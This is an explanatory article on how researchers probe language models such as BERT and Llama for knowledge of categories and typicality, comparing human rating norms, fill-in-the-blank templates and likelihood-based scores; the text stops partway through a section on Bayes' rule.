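# Probing language models for knowledge of categories: how the choice of probe changes the result

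## Categories, typicality and what a probe measures

Language models, such as BERT (released by Google in 2018) and the GPT and Llama families, are programs that predict words in text. Because they learn mainly from text, researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science have asked how much they learn about the categories people use, for example that a robin is a bird, and a better example of one than a penguin is. To find out, researchers use a probe, a procedure that turns a model's outputs or internal vectors into a score for some piece of knowledge. Two probes can give quite different results for the same model. Much of the difficulty comes from a mismatch between what the human data describe and what a model computes.

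### Membership and typicality

A category is a class such as "bird", and an exemplar is a member of it, such as "robin". Category membership is a yes-or-no relation between the two. Robins and penguins are birds, and bats are not. Linguists call this relation hypernymy when it holds between words, so "bird" is a hypernym of "robin". Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an exemplar to be, and it comes in degrees. A penguin is a bird, but people judge it to be a poor example of one.

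In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, the psychologist Rosch (1975) contrasted this graded structure with an older view she found in philosophy, psychology, linguistics and anthropology. On that view, a category has a short list of defining features, and everything that has them belongs equally. Color words had already raised doubts about this, because people seem to learn and remember a color by its clearest cases, with other shades belonging to it to lesser degrees. Rosch asked whether ordinary classes of objects, such as fruit and furniture, have the same kind of structure.

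Typicality ratings do not determine category membership. In Uyeda and Mandler's (1980) *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, students rated words from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Chicken received a mean rating of 4.32 as a bird, though it clearly is one. Wood was rated a better example of a carpenter's tool (2.72) than chisel (3.64), though wood is the material a carpenter works on. Any cutoff that counted chisel as a tool would therefore count wood as one too.

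Part of the problem is Rosch's rating scale. Her instructions assigned a 7 to anything that fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all", so a 7 can mean either an atypical bird or something that isn't a bird. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), who digitized several of the classic data sets, report in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that the bird list in her smaller 1973 study even included a bat. One of the sets they digitized, published by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978, avoids this confusion because it has separate ratings for typicality and certainty of membership.

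Membership also has unclear cases. People disagree about whether chess and hiking are sports, for example. *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization* (Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. One person may think that a sport needs competition while another thinks that it needs effort, or both may think that it needs effort but differ on whether hiking takes enough. Treating membership as yes-or-no is therefore a simplification that works for robins, penguins and bats but less well for chess.

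### How psychologists collected the ratings

Human norms are published averages of people's typicality ratings, and researchers compare models against them. For Rosch's norms, 209 students in three psychology classes filled in forms as part of their class work. Each page had a category name at the top and 50 to 60 words below it, each followed by a blank for a number from 1 to 7. The instructions illustrated typicality first with colors ("some reds are redder than others") and then with dogs, explaining that a retriever is a better example of a dog than a Pekinese, regardless of whether one likes Pekinese.

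To choose the categories, she started with concrete nouns that were reasonably frequent in a large sample of written English. She kept categories that contained at least five of these nouns and whose members could be shown unambiguously in a picture. Seventeen qualified, but she dropped seven for reasons such as ambiguity ("animal" often just means "mammal") or overlap with many other categories ("food"). The remaining ten were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing. The words to rate came from an earlier study in which people had named as many members of each category as they could.

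Later descriptions of this procedure conflict. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, write that Rosch's participants scored a taxonomic sentence, such as "A robin is a bird". Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, write that participants rated "goodness of example". The second description is correct, since the forms had a category name and a list of words, and no sentences. The confusion may have started with Rosch's 1973 work, where people judged sentences of the form "A robin is a bird" true or false in a timed task. Renner and colleagues attribute some of the differences between their results on American and British norms to this supposed difference in procedure, so that explanation has little support.

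Lorna Morrow and Frances Duffy published the British norms in 2005 as part of a study of memory in healthy old age. Their 54 participants, some young and some aged 62 or more, rated pairs of a category and an exemplar, again on a seven-point scale. Renner and colleagues removed multiword entries and very small categories, which left 11 categories, ranging from 29 exemplars (vegetables) to 128 (animals). Similar trimming explains why the American norms seem to change size from paper to paper. Misra and colleagues use 565 items, Shani and colleagues count 552, and Renner and colleagues keep about 470. Correlations from different papers are therefore based on somewhat different lists.

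Typicality is of interest because it predicts a good deal of what people do beyond rating examples on a form. Misra and colleagues collect the main findings. People confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "A penguin is a bird". They tend to name typical birds early when asked to list birds, and they learn a new category faster from typical examples. They also extend an unfamiliar property to all birds more readily when told that robins have it than when told that penguins do.

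It is harder to say how much of this is due to typicality itself. The exemplars that people rate as typical also tend to be those that come to mind first, and in Uyeda and Mandler's data the two measures had an average correlation of 0.546. Typicality correlated much more weakly with frequency in print, at 0.199. Hampton (1997), in *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions*, tried to separate two explanations of the speed differences, association between words and similarity. He compared categorization times with how often people name an exemplar, how familiar it is, and how typical they rate it. The same ambiguity arises with a language model, which might link "robin" to "bird" because the words often appear together in text.

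### Rank correlation

Most studies in this field use Spearman's rank correlation to compare a model with people, or one group of people with another. It measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 (one is the reverse of the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). For example, if people order five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, owl, ostrich, penguin, and a model's scores order them as robin, owl, sparrow, penguin, ostrich, the correlation is 0.8.

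| Exemplar | Rank from people | Rank from model | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sparrow | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| owl | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ostrich | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| penguin | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When no two exemplars tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of exemplars. Here the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

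Five exemplars are very few, so this apparent close agreement could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five birds, eight score 0.8 or better, so a random order would score at least 0.8 about one time in fifteen. This is one reason studies use dozens of exemplars per category and then average over categories.

The measure also ignores distances. If people found ostriches and penguins almost equally poor examples of birds, swapping the two would lower the model's result as much as swapping two birds that people judged far apart but that were next to each other in rank. The 0.8 doesn't measure whether the model can tell birds from other animals, since all five exemplars are birds, and the same model could give a bat a higher score than any of them.

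### How far the norms agree

Within a single sample the ratings are very stable. When Rosch randomly split her students in half, the two groups' mean ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Ratings by students from the west and east coasts of the United States correlated at 0.92 or higher. The length of the list didn't matter much either. For six categories, Rosch had earlier ratings of only six exemplars each, and those six kept exactly the same order when they were rated in lists of 50 or 60 words.

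Agreement between samples depends heavily on who the raters are. Morrow and Duffy's younger and older adults agreed well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.857 over 11 categories. Renner and colleagues compared each group with the American norms of 1975, using the exemplars that both lists share, and found correlations of only 0.656 for the younger group and 0.574 for the older group. Uyeda and Mandler tested 100 Californian students five years after Rosch's publication, with nearly the same instructions, and the students' rankings correlated with hers at 0.867 over her ten categories. The table gives the rank correlations for the seven categories that all of these norms cover.

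| Category | British younger and older, 2005 | British younger and US 1975 | British older and US 1975 | US 1980 and US 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.868 | 0.561 | 0.449 | 0.657 |
| Clothes | 0.858 | 0.736 | 0.647 | 0.951 |
| Fruits | 0.891 | 0.871 | 0.680 | 0.921 |
| Furniture | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.547 | 0.938 |
| Tools | 0.791 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.852 |
| Vegetables | 0.885 | 0.326 | 0.227 | 0.796 |
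| Vehicles | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.852 | 0.904 |

Vegetables stand out because two American samples largely agree about them and two British age groups agree even more closely, but the American and British samples, taken thirty years apart, have little in common. Differences in food and local birds probably account for some of the disagreement between the two countries. However, the samples also differ in size, and these data can't separate the effect of country from that of date.

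Rankings of birds are also unreliable because dove, bluejay, robin and sparrow all have means between 2.04 and 2.16 in the 1980 ratings, so a tiny shift in the averages changes their order. Even between two random halves of that sample, agreement on the order of birds was only 0.784.

A model that reproduced the younger British ratings perfectly would still score only about 0.66 against the American ones, so 0.5 is a better result than it first appears. Renner and colleagues treat the correlation of 0.574 between their two sources as "human performance". This is a reasonable benchmark, but a model can exceed it. Rosch's averages contain very little noise, so a model that had learned to judge typicality as American students did in the 1970s could score close to 1 against them. A low correlation may therefore mean either that the model orders exemplars badly or that its ordering matches the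 judgments of a different population.

Morrow and Duffy's older participants gave higher ratings than the younger ones in all but two categories. Verheyen and colleagues point out that this could reflect a broader notion of membership or merely a habit of using the upper end of the scale. Rank correlation uses only the order of the ratings, so a uniform shift of this kind does not affect it.

### What a language model provides

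A model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, but rarer ones are often split into several. Misra and colleagues note that RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". Because "ich" is almost certain to follow "ostr", its high probability can inflate the score of the whole word for reasons unrelated to birds.

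An incremental model, such as GPT or Llama, predicts the next token from the tokens to its left. Given "A robin is a", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including "bird". The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A masked model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. In "The ___ flew away", it can use the words after the blank, which make "bird" and "airplane" likely. Multiplying a masked model's predictions does not give the probability of the sentence in the same way, because each prediction already depends on later words. Many papers call masked models encoders and incremental models decoders.

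The model first looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. This vector is the token's static embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. The model then applies a series of layers before making its prediction. Each layer computes a new vector for each position by mixing in information from other positions, though an incremental model can use only those to the left. BERT in its standard size has 12 layers. A token vector is the vector at a given layer for one occurrence of a word in one sentence. For example, "orange" has the same static embedding in a sentence about juice as in a sentence about paint, but its token vectors in the two sentences differ.

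Researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the vectors for "robin" and "bird" have a higher cosine than those for "penguin" and "bird", a researcher may take that as a sign that robins are more typical birds. The sign may be unreliable, because a vector also reflects much else about how a word is used. Vector methods also need access to a model's internals, which is why Shani and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

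### Concepts outside context, words inside it

Typicality relates two concepts. The students who rated "robin" were judging how typical robins are as birds, without a sentence or situation to consider. A language model provides probabilities for tokens in a given context and vectors for particular occurrences of a word, but it has no entry for the concept itself. The norms therefore concern types (the word "robin" in general), while the model's outputs concern tokens (a particular "robin" in a particular sentence). Renner and colleagues give this gap as the reason probing for typicality is harder than it looks.

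Shani and colleagues use static embeddings, which do not depend on a sentence, because they resemble the isolated words on a rating form. But a person who sees "orange" listed under "fruit" thinks of the fruit at once, whereas the static embedding of "orange" combines the fruit, the color and the phone company. Also, a word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens has no single static embedding.

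Researchers disagree about how often words' multiple meanings cause problems. Using WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words, Renner and colleagues found that the category names in the American norms have 4.9 senses on average and the exemplars 4.7. Counting only noun senses lowers the averages to 3.4 and 3.1. Shani and colleagues regard such ambiguity as rare in their data and too slight to explain their results. These positions are closer than they sound because WordNet draws fine distinctions. For example, it has six entries for "bird", most of which would confuse few readers.

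Putting the word into a sentence picks out a meaning, but it can also change how typical the thing it names is of its category. Connell and Ramscar (2001) describe experiments by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben in which the sentence "The bird walked across the barnyard" made chicken, not robin, the typical bird. People's ratings of the words in isolation no longer predicted their responses once they had a context. A model that favored "chicken" in a barnyard sentence would therefore be behaving as people do, but it would score lower against the norms.

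Every probe therefore requires choices that the norms do not determine: the word that stands for the concept ("robin" or "robins"), the sentence or sentences around it, the probability or layer to record, and the way to reduce all of this to one number per exemplar. A poor choice in any of these yields a weak probe, which can score low even when the model holds the knowledge in a form that another procedure would recover. The simplest method is to write the context by hand, such as "A robin is a ___", and see how the model fills the blank.

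## Fill-in-the-blank templates

A sentence with a blank, such as "A robin is a ___", is a cloze template. Psychologists have long asked people to complete such sentences and recorded the share who chose each word. Masked models such as BERT can also fill in the blank without extra training. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested models this way on facts, such as where Dante was born, and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled in the blank correctly. Early work on categories often interpreted scores the same way.

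### From a blank to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a template, such as "A(n) X is a ___".
2. Put an exemplar in place of X and leave the category word blank.
3. Record the probability the model gives to each word in its vocabulary at the blank, and rank the words by it.
4. Count a success if an accepted answer is among the first k words.

Accuracy is the share of exemplars that succeed. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) lists the top five words that the larger of BERT's two standard versions predicts for several such sentences.

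| Template | Top five words, in order | Rank of the category word |
|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ___ | bird, robin, person, hunter, pigeon | 1 |
| A daisy is a ___ | daisy, rose, flower, berry, tree | 3 |
| A hammer is a ___ | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device | 2 |

With k = 1, only the answer for the robin counts as correct, so accuracy is one third. With k = 5, accuracy is 100%. Some studies avoid choosing k and report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. In this example, the mean is (1 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3, or about 0.61. A model that always put the right answer second would score 0.5.

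The set of accepted answers matters as much as k. A hammer is a device as well as a tool, so a model that ranked "device" first would fail if only "tool" counted. Some researchers compare only how the model ranks a fixed list of category words. If the list for these three sentences were bird, flower, tree and tool, BERT would get all of them right even at k = 1, because none of the words it ranks above "flower" for the daisy are on the list.

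Even the article before the blank can change the predictions. When Ettinger changed the hammer sentence to end in "an ___", the top five became "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". A template ending in "a" therefore makes "insect" or "animal" very hard to retrieve, while one that always uses the right article reveals part of the answer. A single blank also holds only one token, so researchers usually drop categories whose names BERT's vocabulary splits into several tokens.

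### Adding "not"

Ettinger took 18 exemplars and nine categories from a 1983 study of brain responses by Ira Fischler and colleagues. She used them to make 72 sentences, half of them with "not", each ending in either the right category or a wrong one. She also put a period after the blank to signal that a single word should fill it.

For the sentences without "not", both versions of BERT had the right category among their top five words for all 18 exemplars. When only the top word counted, accuracy was just 38.9% for the smaller version and 44.4% for the larger. In every miss, BERT repeated the exemplar, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but doesn't name the category.

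Ettinger tested negation by comparing the probabilities BERT gave to two words, such as "bird" and "tree" in "A robin is a ___". "Bird" makes this sentence true and "tree" makes it false, and adding "not" reverses this. Both versions of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in every sentence without "not" and in none with it. For "A robin is not a ___", the larger version's top two words were "robin" and "bird".

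BERT links robins with birds strongly enough to override "not". The result is still evidence against treating a filled blank as a statement that the model holds to be true. But the test is hard for a program that predicts text, because people rarely write sentences like "A robin is not a tree". An early brain response in Fischler's participants showed a similar pattern, with "bird" as the more expected word after "A robin is not a", although people given time to think know that "A robin is not a bird" is false.

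Ettinger also tried sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with "easy" and "difficult" as the options. The larger BERT favored the true word in every negative sentence of this kind, but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___". There were only 16 base sentences in all, and Ettinger suspects that BERT did better on the natural ones because they resemble more of its training text.

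### Singular and plural

A correct answer to "A robin is a ___" is evidence that this template retrieves the category word. Testing whether the model applies the category consistently requires other sentences that depend on the same fact. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* by changing "A robin is a ___" to "Robins are ___".

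A later study kept Ettinger's nine categories but collected 576 exemplars from WordNet, using only words with a single sense. Many were much rarer than "robin" or "daisy". With the whole vocabulary to choose from, BERT ranked the expected category first for 23.1% of them and in the top five for 49.0%, compared with 100% in the top five for Ettinger's 18 exemplars. In a sample of 50 errors, 14% were valid categories outside the nine. Other errors were useless, such as "An imaret is a noun", or repeated part of the word, such as "A penknife is a pen".

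For the main comparison, they ranked only the nine category words, using the singular or plural as each sentence required. The table gives the percentage correct for BERT and three simpler methods.

| Method | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common category | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| BERT, with only the exemplar before the blank ("robin ___") | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 |
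| Word2Vec, category with the most similar static embedding | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 |
| BERT, with the full template | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 |

BERT's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.1% when the template changed from singular to plural, and it got just over a third of the exemplars right in both forms. It made mistakes even on common words like "car", ranking "trees" above "vehicles" for "Cars are ___". The plural template scored only about four points higher than no template. Word2Vec, an older and far simpler method, was more consistent than BERT.

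BERT's answers to the singular and plural forms seem to be related, though. Of the exemplars it got right in the singular, it also got 54% right in the plural, compared with only 23% of those it got wrong in the singular. But the relationship is too weak for a correct answer in one form to reliably carry over to the other.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that BERT may be recalling phrases from its training text. When Wikipedia contained the exact statement "[exemplar] is a [category]", BERT was right 78.3% of the time. This is suggestive, but such pairs probably also contain more familiar words, so BERT may have done well because it knows common words better, not because it recalled the phrase.

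### Other sentence patterns

If one template gives a poor result, another may do better. *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting* (Hanna and Mareček, 2021) compared several templates on 863 words from 25 categories, taken from lists that people produced when asked to name members of a category. The table shows the percentage of words for which BERT's top-ranked answer was correct. The first column counts only the category from the original list as correct. The second does the same after deleting any answer that repeats the tested word. The third also deletes repetitions, but accepts any broader term that WordNet gives for the tested word.

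| Template | Listed category | Repetitions deleted | WordNet terms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(n) X is a ___. | 30.3 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| A(n) X is a type of ___. | 16.2 | 31.4 | 43.0 |
| a ___, such as a(n) X | 48.3 | 50.3 | 57.6 |
| My favorite ___ is a(n) X. | 35.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 |
| A(n) X is a ___. So is a(n) Y. | 51.7 | 57.4 | 61.5 |

The template "is a type of" states the relation most explicitly but did worst. Hanna and Mareček think it is rarer in BERT's training text. The "such as" pattern, which Marti Hearst proposed in 1992 for finding category pairs in ordinary text, did much better. The best template added a second exemplar, Y, which helps with ambiguous words, since "orange" next to "purple" can only be a color. However, they picked Y from the same category, which requires knowing the answer. When they chose Y automatically, using static embeddings, accuracy fell from 57.4%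 to 47.2%.

Even these scores undercount correct answers. Hanna and Mareček checked 100 of the supposed errors from the "such as" pattern by hand and judged 35% of them correct, including "felony" for "embezzlement". That would raise the pattern's accuracy from 48.3% to about 66%. By the same check, "My favorite ___" would be about 76% accurate, so accepting more answers reverses the ranking of the two templates.

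High-scoring templates also fail on some words. On a harder list of 1,500 words, the "such as" pattern produced "few" among the top 15 predictions for 438 words, probably because "a few, such as Minneapolis" is good English. With "My favorite ___", the top prediction was "word" for 305 of the 1,500. Both predictions complete the sentence well without naming a useful category, because a template elicits likely words and the category is only one of them.

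### Odd wording or missing knowledge?

A defender of BERT could object that the plural test, "Robins are ___", is a poor way to ask for a category. Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, point out that the plural blank invites adjectives and verbs. BERT completed "Carrots are ___" with the sensible answers "grown", "eaten" and "orange".

They compared this wording with "___ such as carrots" on six data sets, one of them the exemplars of Ravichander and colleagues. For those exemplars, they counted a success only if the right category was among BERT's top ten predictions from its whole vocabulary for both the singular and the plural form. The "is a" and "are" templates succeeded for 4.5% of the exemplars, and the "such as" templates for 46.0%. Adding a second exemplar, which BERT supplied by filling the blank in phrases like "such as dogs and ___", raised the "such as" result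 to 51.6%. The second exemplar helped most with rare words. For example, BERT completed "A kea is a ___" with "fish", but "___ such as keas and parrots" with "birds".

The fact that adjectives can follow "Cars are" doesn't fully explain the low score for plurals. Ravichander and colleagues ranked only nine nouns, so no adjective could have pushed "vehicles" below "trees". All nine nouns may be so improbable after "Cars are" that their order is poor evidence of what a model knows about cars. The "such as" results support this explanation, since that template recovers many categories from the same plural exemplars. The low plural score was therefore at least partly due to a weak probe.

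BERT holds more category knowledge than the plural template recovered, but its answers still depend heavily on phrasing, even among phrasings that suit the task. Liu and colleagues tested six wordings in the "such as" family, including "___, especially X" and "X and other ___". The right category appeared in BERT's top ten answers under all six wordings for only 32.8% of the exemplars.

### Blanks for properties

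The same method can test what a model associates with a category's properties. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) blanked out the concept and listed properties that people had named for it. For "A ___ has fur", RoBERTa's top words were "dog", "cat" and "fox". When the sentence also described the thing as a big, brown animal that eats, has claws and teeth, and lives in woods, the top word was "bear".

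Across 266 concepts, the larger RoBERTa's mean reciprocal rank was 0.23 when the prompt gave one property. With ten properties, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85, and the larger RoBERTa did best. Scores rose more with properties that more people had named. Visual properties helped less than facts about function or habitat, perhaps partly because the average perceptual property applied to about twice as many concepts as the others did and so ruled out fewer.

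Templates that name a concept and ask for a property are harder to score. Weir and colleagues gave RoBERTa "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", and its top words were "teeth", "claws" and "eyes". People most often said "fur", then "claws", then "teeth". Bears do have eyes, but people asked to describe something tend to mention what sets it apart. The participants also knew they were listing properties, whereas the model had only the sentence.

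Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, tested whether BERT would fill a blank with adjectives that people had listed for 509 nouns. Their best template, "Most balloons are ___", put at least one listed adjective in BERT's top ten for 56.4% of the nouns. Plural templates generally did better than singular ones, the opposite of the result for categories. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, because a blank after "are" suits an adjective. It also makes it unlikely that plurals are difficult in general.

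As with categories, a fixed answer list penalized reasonable answers. The list for "mittens" had only "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT's answers included "thick", "white" and "black". People also find it hard to decide which answers are reasonable. Two linguistics graduates who judged BERT's adjectives for 90 nouns agreed only moderately better than chance (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

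Apidianaki and Garí Soler then blanked the first word instead, as in "___ bananas are healthy", to test whether BERT treats some properties as more widely true than others. This measures how typical a property is of a noun, rather than how typical a robin is of birds. In 788 of their noun–adjective pairs, the adjective named a property that people assign to all or most instances of the noun. In another 808, the property holds for only some instances, such as "red" for apples. When "all" and "some" were both in the smaller BERT's top ten predictions, it ranked "all" higher for 56% of the first group, but "some" higher for only 34% of the second. So "all" tended to come first in both groups. The most likely word was usually "the", and the ranking largely followed how common the words are in English. On this evidence BERT does not distinguish typical properties from the rest, but the template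 is not a sensitive test, because "the" fits the blank so well.

### People and Llama on the same blanks

A model's low score is hard to interpret without a human score on the same sentences. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) tested 48 people on the same sentences as BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 3, an incremental model that Meta released in 2024. The test covered six relations between words, including hypernymy, its reverse (naming a member of a category), parts and wholes, synonyms and opposites.

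Cao and colleagues' design deals with several of the problems above. It used seven templates for hypernymy and accepted an average of 8.9 answers for each word. Where a template needed an article before the blank, they ran it with both "a" and "an" and weighted the results by how common each article is in English. A response counted as correct if its top-ranked word was an accepted answer. On all relations except opposites, people scored between 0.54 and 0.75, while the best models typically scored about 0.30. On hypernymy, the better Llama beat the better masked model by only 0.07, and the Llama with 8 billion parameters generally did better than the one with 70 billion.

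People scored well below 1, so the templates and answer lists are imperfect even for fluent speakers, and 0.30 is not as bad as it looks. The comparison favors people in two ways. First, they had instructions to type nouns, whereas the models saw only the sentence. For "An answer is similar to a ___", the two Llamas' second-ranked words were "in" and "but". Second, the templates stop at the blank, without the period that Ettinger added. An incremental model may well continue "A robin is a" with "small", on the way to "small bird", and this counts as a failure. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains, but a larger model that writes more varied English could lose points for it. Llama 3 is also an old model now, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

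Cao and colleagues also compared the order in which people and models ranked their answers. For hypernymy, which concerns the categories that come to mind for a word (such as "fruit" before "color" for "orange"), the best model scored 0.22 on a scale where 1 means an identical response. Measuring typicality as the human norms do would require the reverse question, which members come to mind for a category such as "bird". Cao and colleagues left that reverse relation out of the comparison because people's answers were spread almost evenly, with an average entropy above 0.95, where 1 is perfectly even.

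That is weak evidence that no member stands out, because only four people answered each item, with up to five words each. If their answers covered seven birds, named 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times, the entropy would be about 0.95, even though everyone named the first bird and only one person named the last.

Top-k scoring is poorly suited to measuring typicality. If "bird" ranks first for both "A robin is a ___" and "A penguin is a ___", robin and penguin get the same score, even if "bird" is much more probable in one sentence than in the other.

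## Scoring words and sentences by their likelihood

A likelihood score uses a model's probabilities and not just the ranking of its answers, so it can order exemplars by typicality, which a count of correct answers can't do. It also works for any word or phrase, including names that take up several tokens. But a probability depends on many things besides category knowledge, such as how common a word is, how the model splits it into tokens and how many other words would fit in its place.

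### Which probability to use

The sentence "A robin is a bird" allows three different scores.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Category given exemplar | log p(bird \| A robin is a) |
| Exemplar given category | log p(robin \| A ___ is a bird) |
| Whole sentence | log p(A robin is a bird) |

Taking logarithms keeps the scores in the same order and turns products into sums. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable word.

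For an incremental model, the whole-sentence score follows from the chain rule:

log p(A robin is a bird) = log p(A) + log p(robin | A) + log p(is | A robin) + log p(a | A robin is) + log p(bird | A robin is a)

Only the last term is the category-given-exemplar score. The second term depends on how common "robin" is after "A", which is unrelated to whether a robin is a bird. A whole-sentence score could therefore put "A dog is a bird" above "A kea is a bird" because "dog" is much more common than "kea".

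An incremental model can't compute the exemplar-given-category score from this sentence, because "bird" comes after the exemplar. The researcher has to reorder the words, for example as "One kind of bird is the robin". A masked model can use the original sentence.

### Masked models and split words

The chain rule doesn't apply to masked models. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, proposed hiding each token of a sentence in turn, scoring it from all the others and adding up the scores. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, tested the version that later studies adopted, which adds log-probabilities:

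PLL = log p(token 1 | all other tokens) + … + log p(token n | all other tokens)

Salazar and colleagues tested pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) scores on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The masked models' PLL scores identified the grammatical sentence up to 3.9 percentage points more often than GPT-2's ordinary probabilities did.

Still, PLL is not the log-probability of the sentence. Each token helps to predict its neighbors, which also help to predict it, so the same information can count twice. Wang and Cho described BERT as a Markov random field (MRF), a kind of model that defines a probability for a whole sequence. Later in 2019, Cho published a follow-up titled "BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF". PLL is therefore best treated as a score for ranking sentences.

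The double counting is worst inside words. For example, RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", and each piece makes the other almost certain. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) compares the original method with two corrections. One hides the token being scored and any later pieces of the same word. The other hides the whole word when scoring any of its pieces. The table applies all three methods to "ostrich", with invented probabilities.

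| Method | "ostr" | "ich" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: hide one piece at a time | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.891 |
| Hide the piece and later pieces | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Hide the whole word | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |

If "robin", a single token, has a probability of 0.001 in the same position, the original method makes "ostrich" almost 900 times as probable as "robin". The first correction makes "ostrich" about a tenth as probable as "robin". The second correction penalizes "ostrich" far too heavily, because it doesn't account for how "ich" almost always follows "ostr".

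Kauf and Ivanova tested the methods on 782 pairs of short sentences, in which BERT splits 19.6% of the words and RoBERTa 40.3%. Longer sentences should generally be less probable, as they were for GPT-2, but with the original method BERT tended to give them higher scores. Both corrections removed this problem. Hiding only the later pieces worked best, and its scores correlated most strongly with word frequency, as expected for words with little context. On BLiMP the gain was small, from 84.2% to 84.7% for standard BERT and from 85.4% to 86.7% for standard RoBERTa. A list of 50 birds or tools probably contains more split words than most BLiMP sentences, so the choice of method could matter more for such lists.

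Averaging the log-probabilities over a word's tokens, another common adjustment, can err in the opposite direction by scoring words with several tokens too high. For "ostrich", averaging turns the corrected probability of 0.000099 into about 0.01, ten times the probability of "robin". Researchers have not settled on a standard. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) scored sentences with one hidden token and again with six, and kept the better result for each task, which slightly inflates the model's scores.

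### Why frequent words win

A model that predicts text well gives common words higher probabilities almost everywhere. Suppose it gives "duck" a probability of 0.01 in "A ___ is a bird" and "wren" a probability of 0.002. By this score, ducks are more typical birds than wrens, but "duck" is also the more common word. The researcher might therefore first measure each word's base rate, which is its probability in a neutral sentence such as "I wrote about a ___".

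| Exemplar | Probability in the bird sentence | Base rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| duck | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2 |
| wren | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 10 |

Mentioning birds makes "duck" twice as probable as usual and "wren" ten times as probable. Dividing each word's probability in this context by its base rate therefore ranks "wren" above "duck", reversing their order by raw probability. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of the word and its context.

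In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction of this kind for multiple-choice questions. One question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is equally sensible but isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" then gets little probability and can lose to a wrong but more common answer such as "Puddle". They divided each option's probability by its probability after a short, uninformative prompt from the same task, such as "the answer is:". They chose a prompt typical of the task because estimates without any context varied wildly.

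One study compared scoring methods on 16 test sets, using eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Depending on the model, the score corrected for how common each answer is was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 86.7% of the sets. On one set of school science questions, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%. On another set, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many right answers in that set were stock phrases, so their commonness was a useful clue.

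Renner and colleagues found that how often an exemplar occurs in Wikipedia sentences correlates at 0.32 with the younger British group's typicality ratings, but at only 0.06 with the American ratings. Dividing by a base rate could therefore remove part of what a researcher is trying to predict, at least for the British norms. The ratio is also unreliable for rare words, because a small error in a tiny base rate changes it a lot. If the base rate of "wren" were 0.001, its ratio would be 2, the same as for "duck".

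Another solution is to turn the question around. By Bayes' rule,

p(exemplar | category) / p(exemplar) = p(category | exemplar) / p(category).

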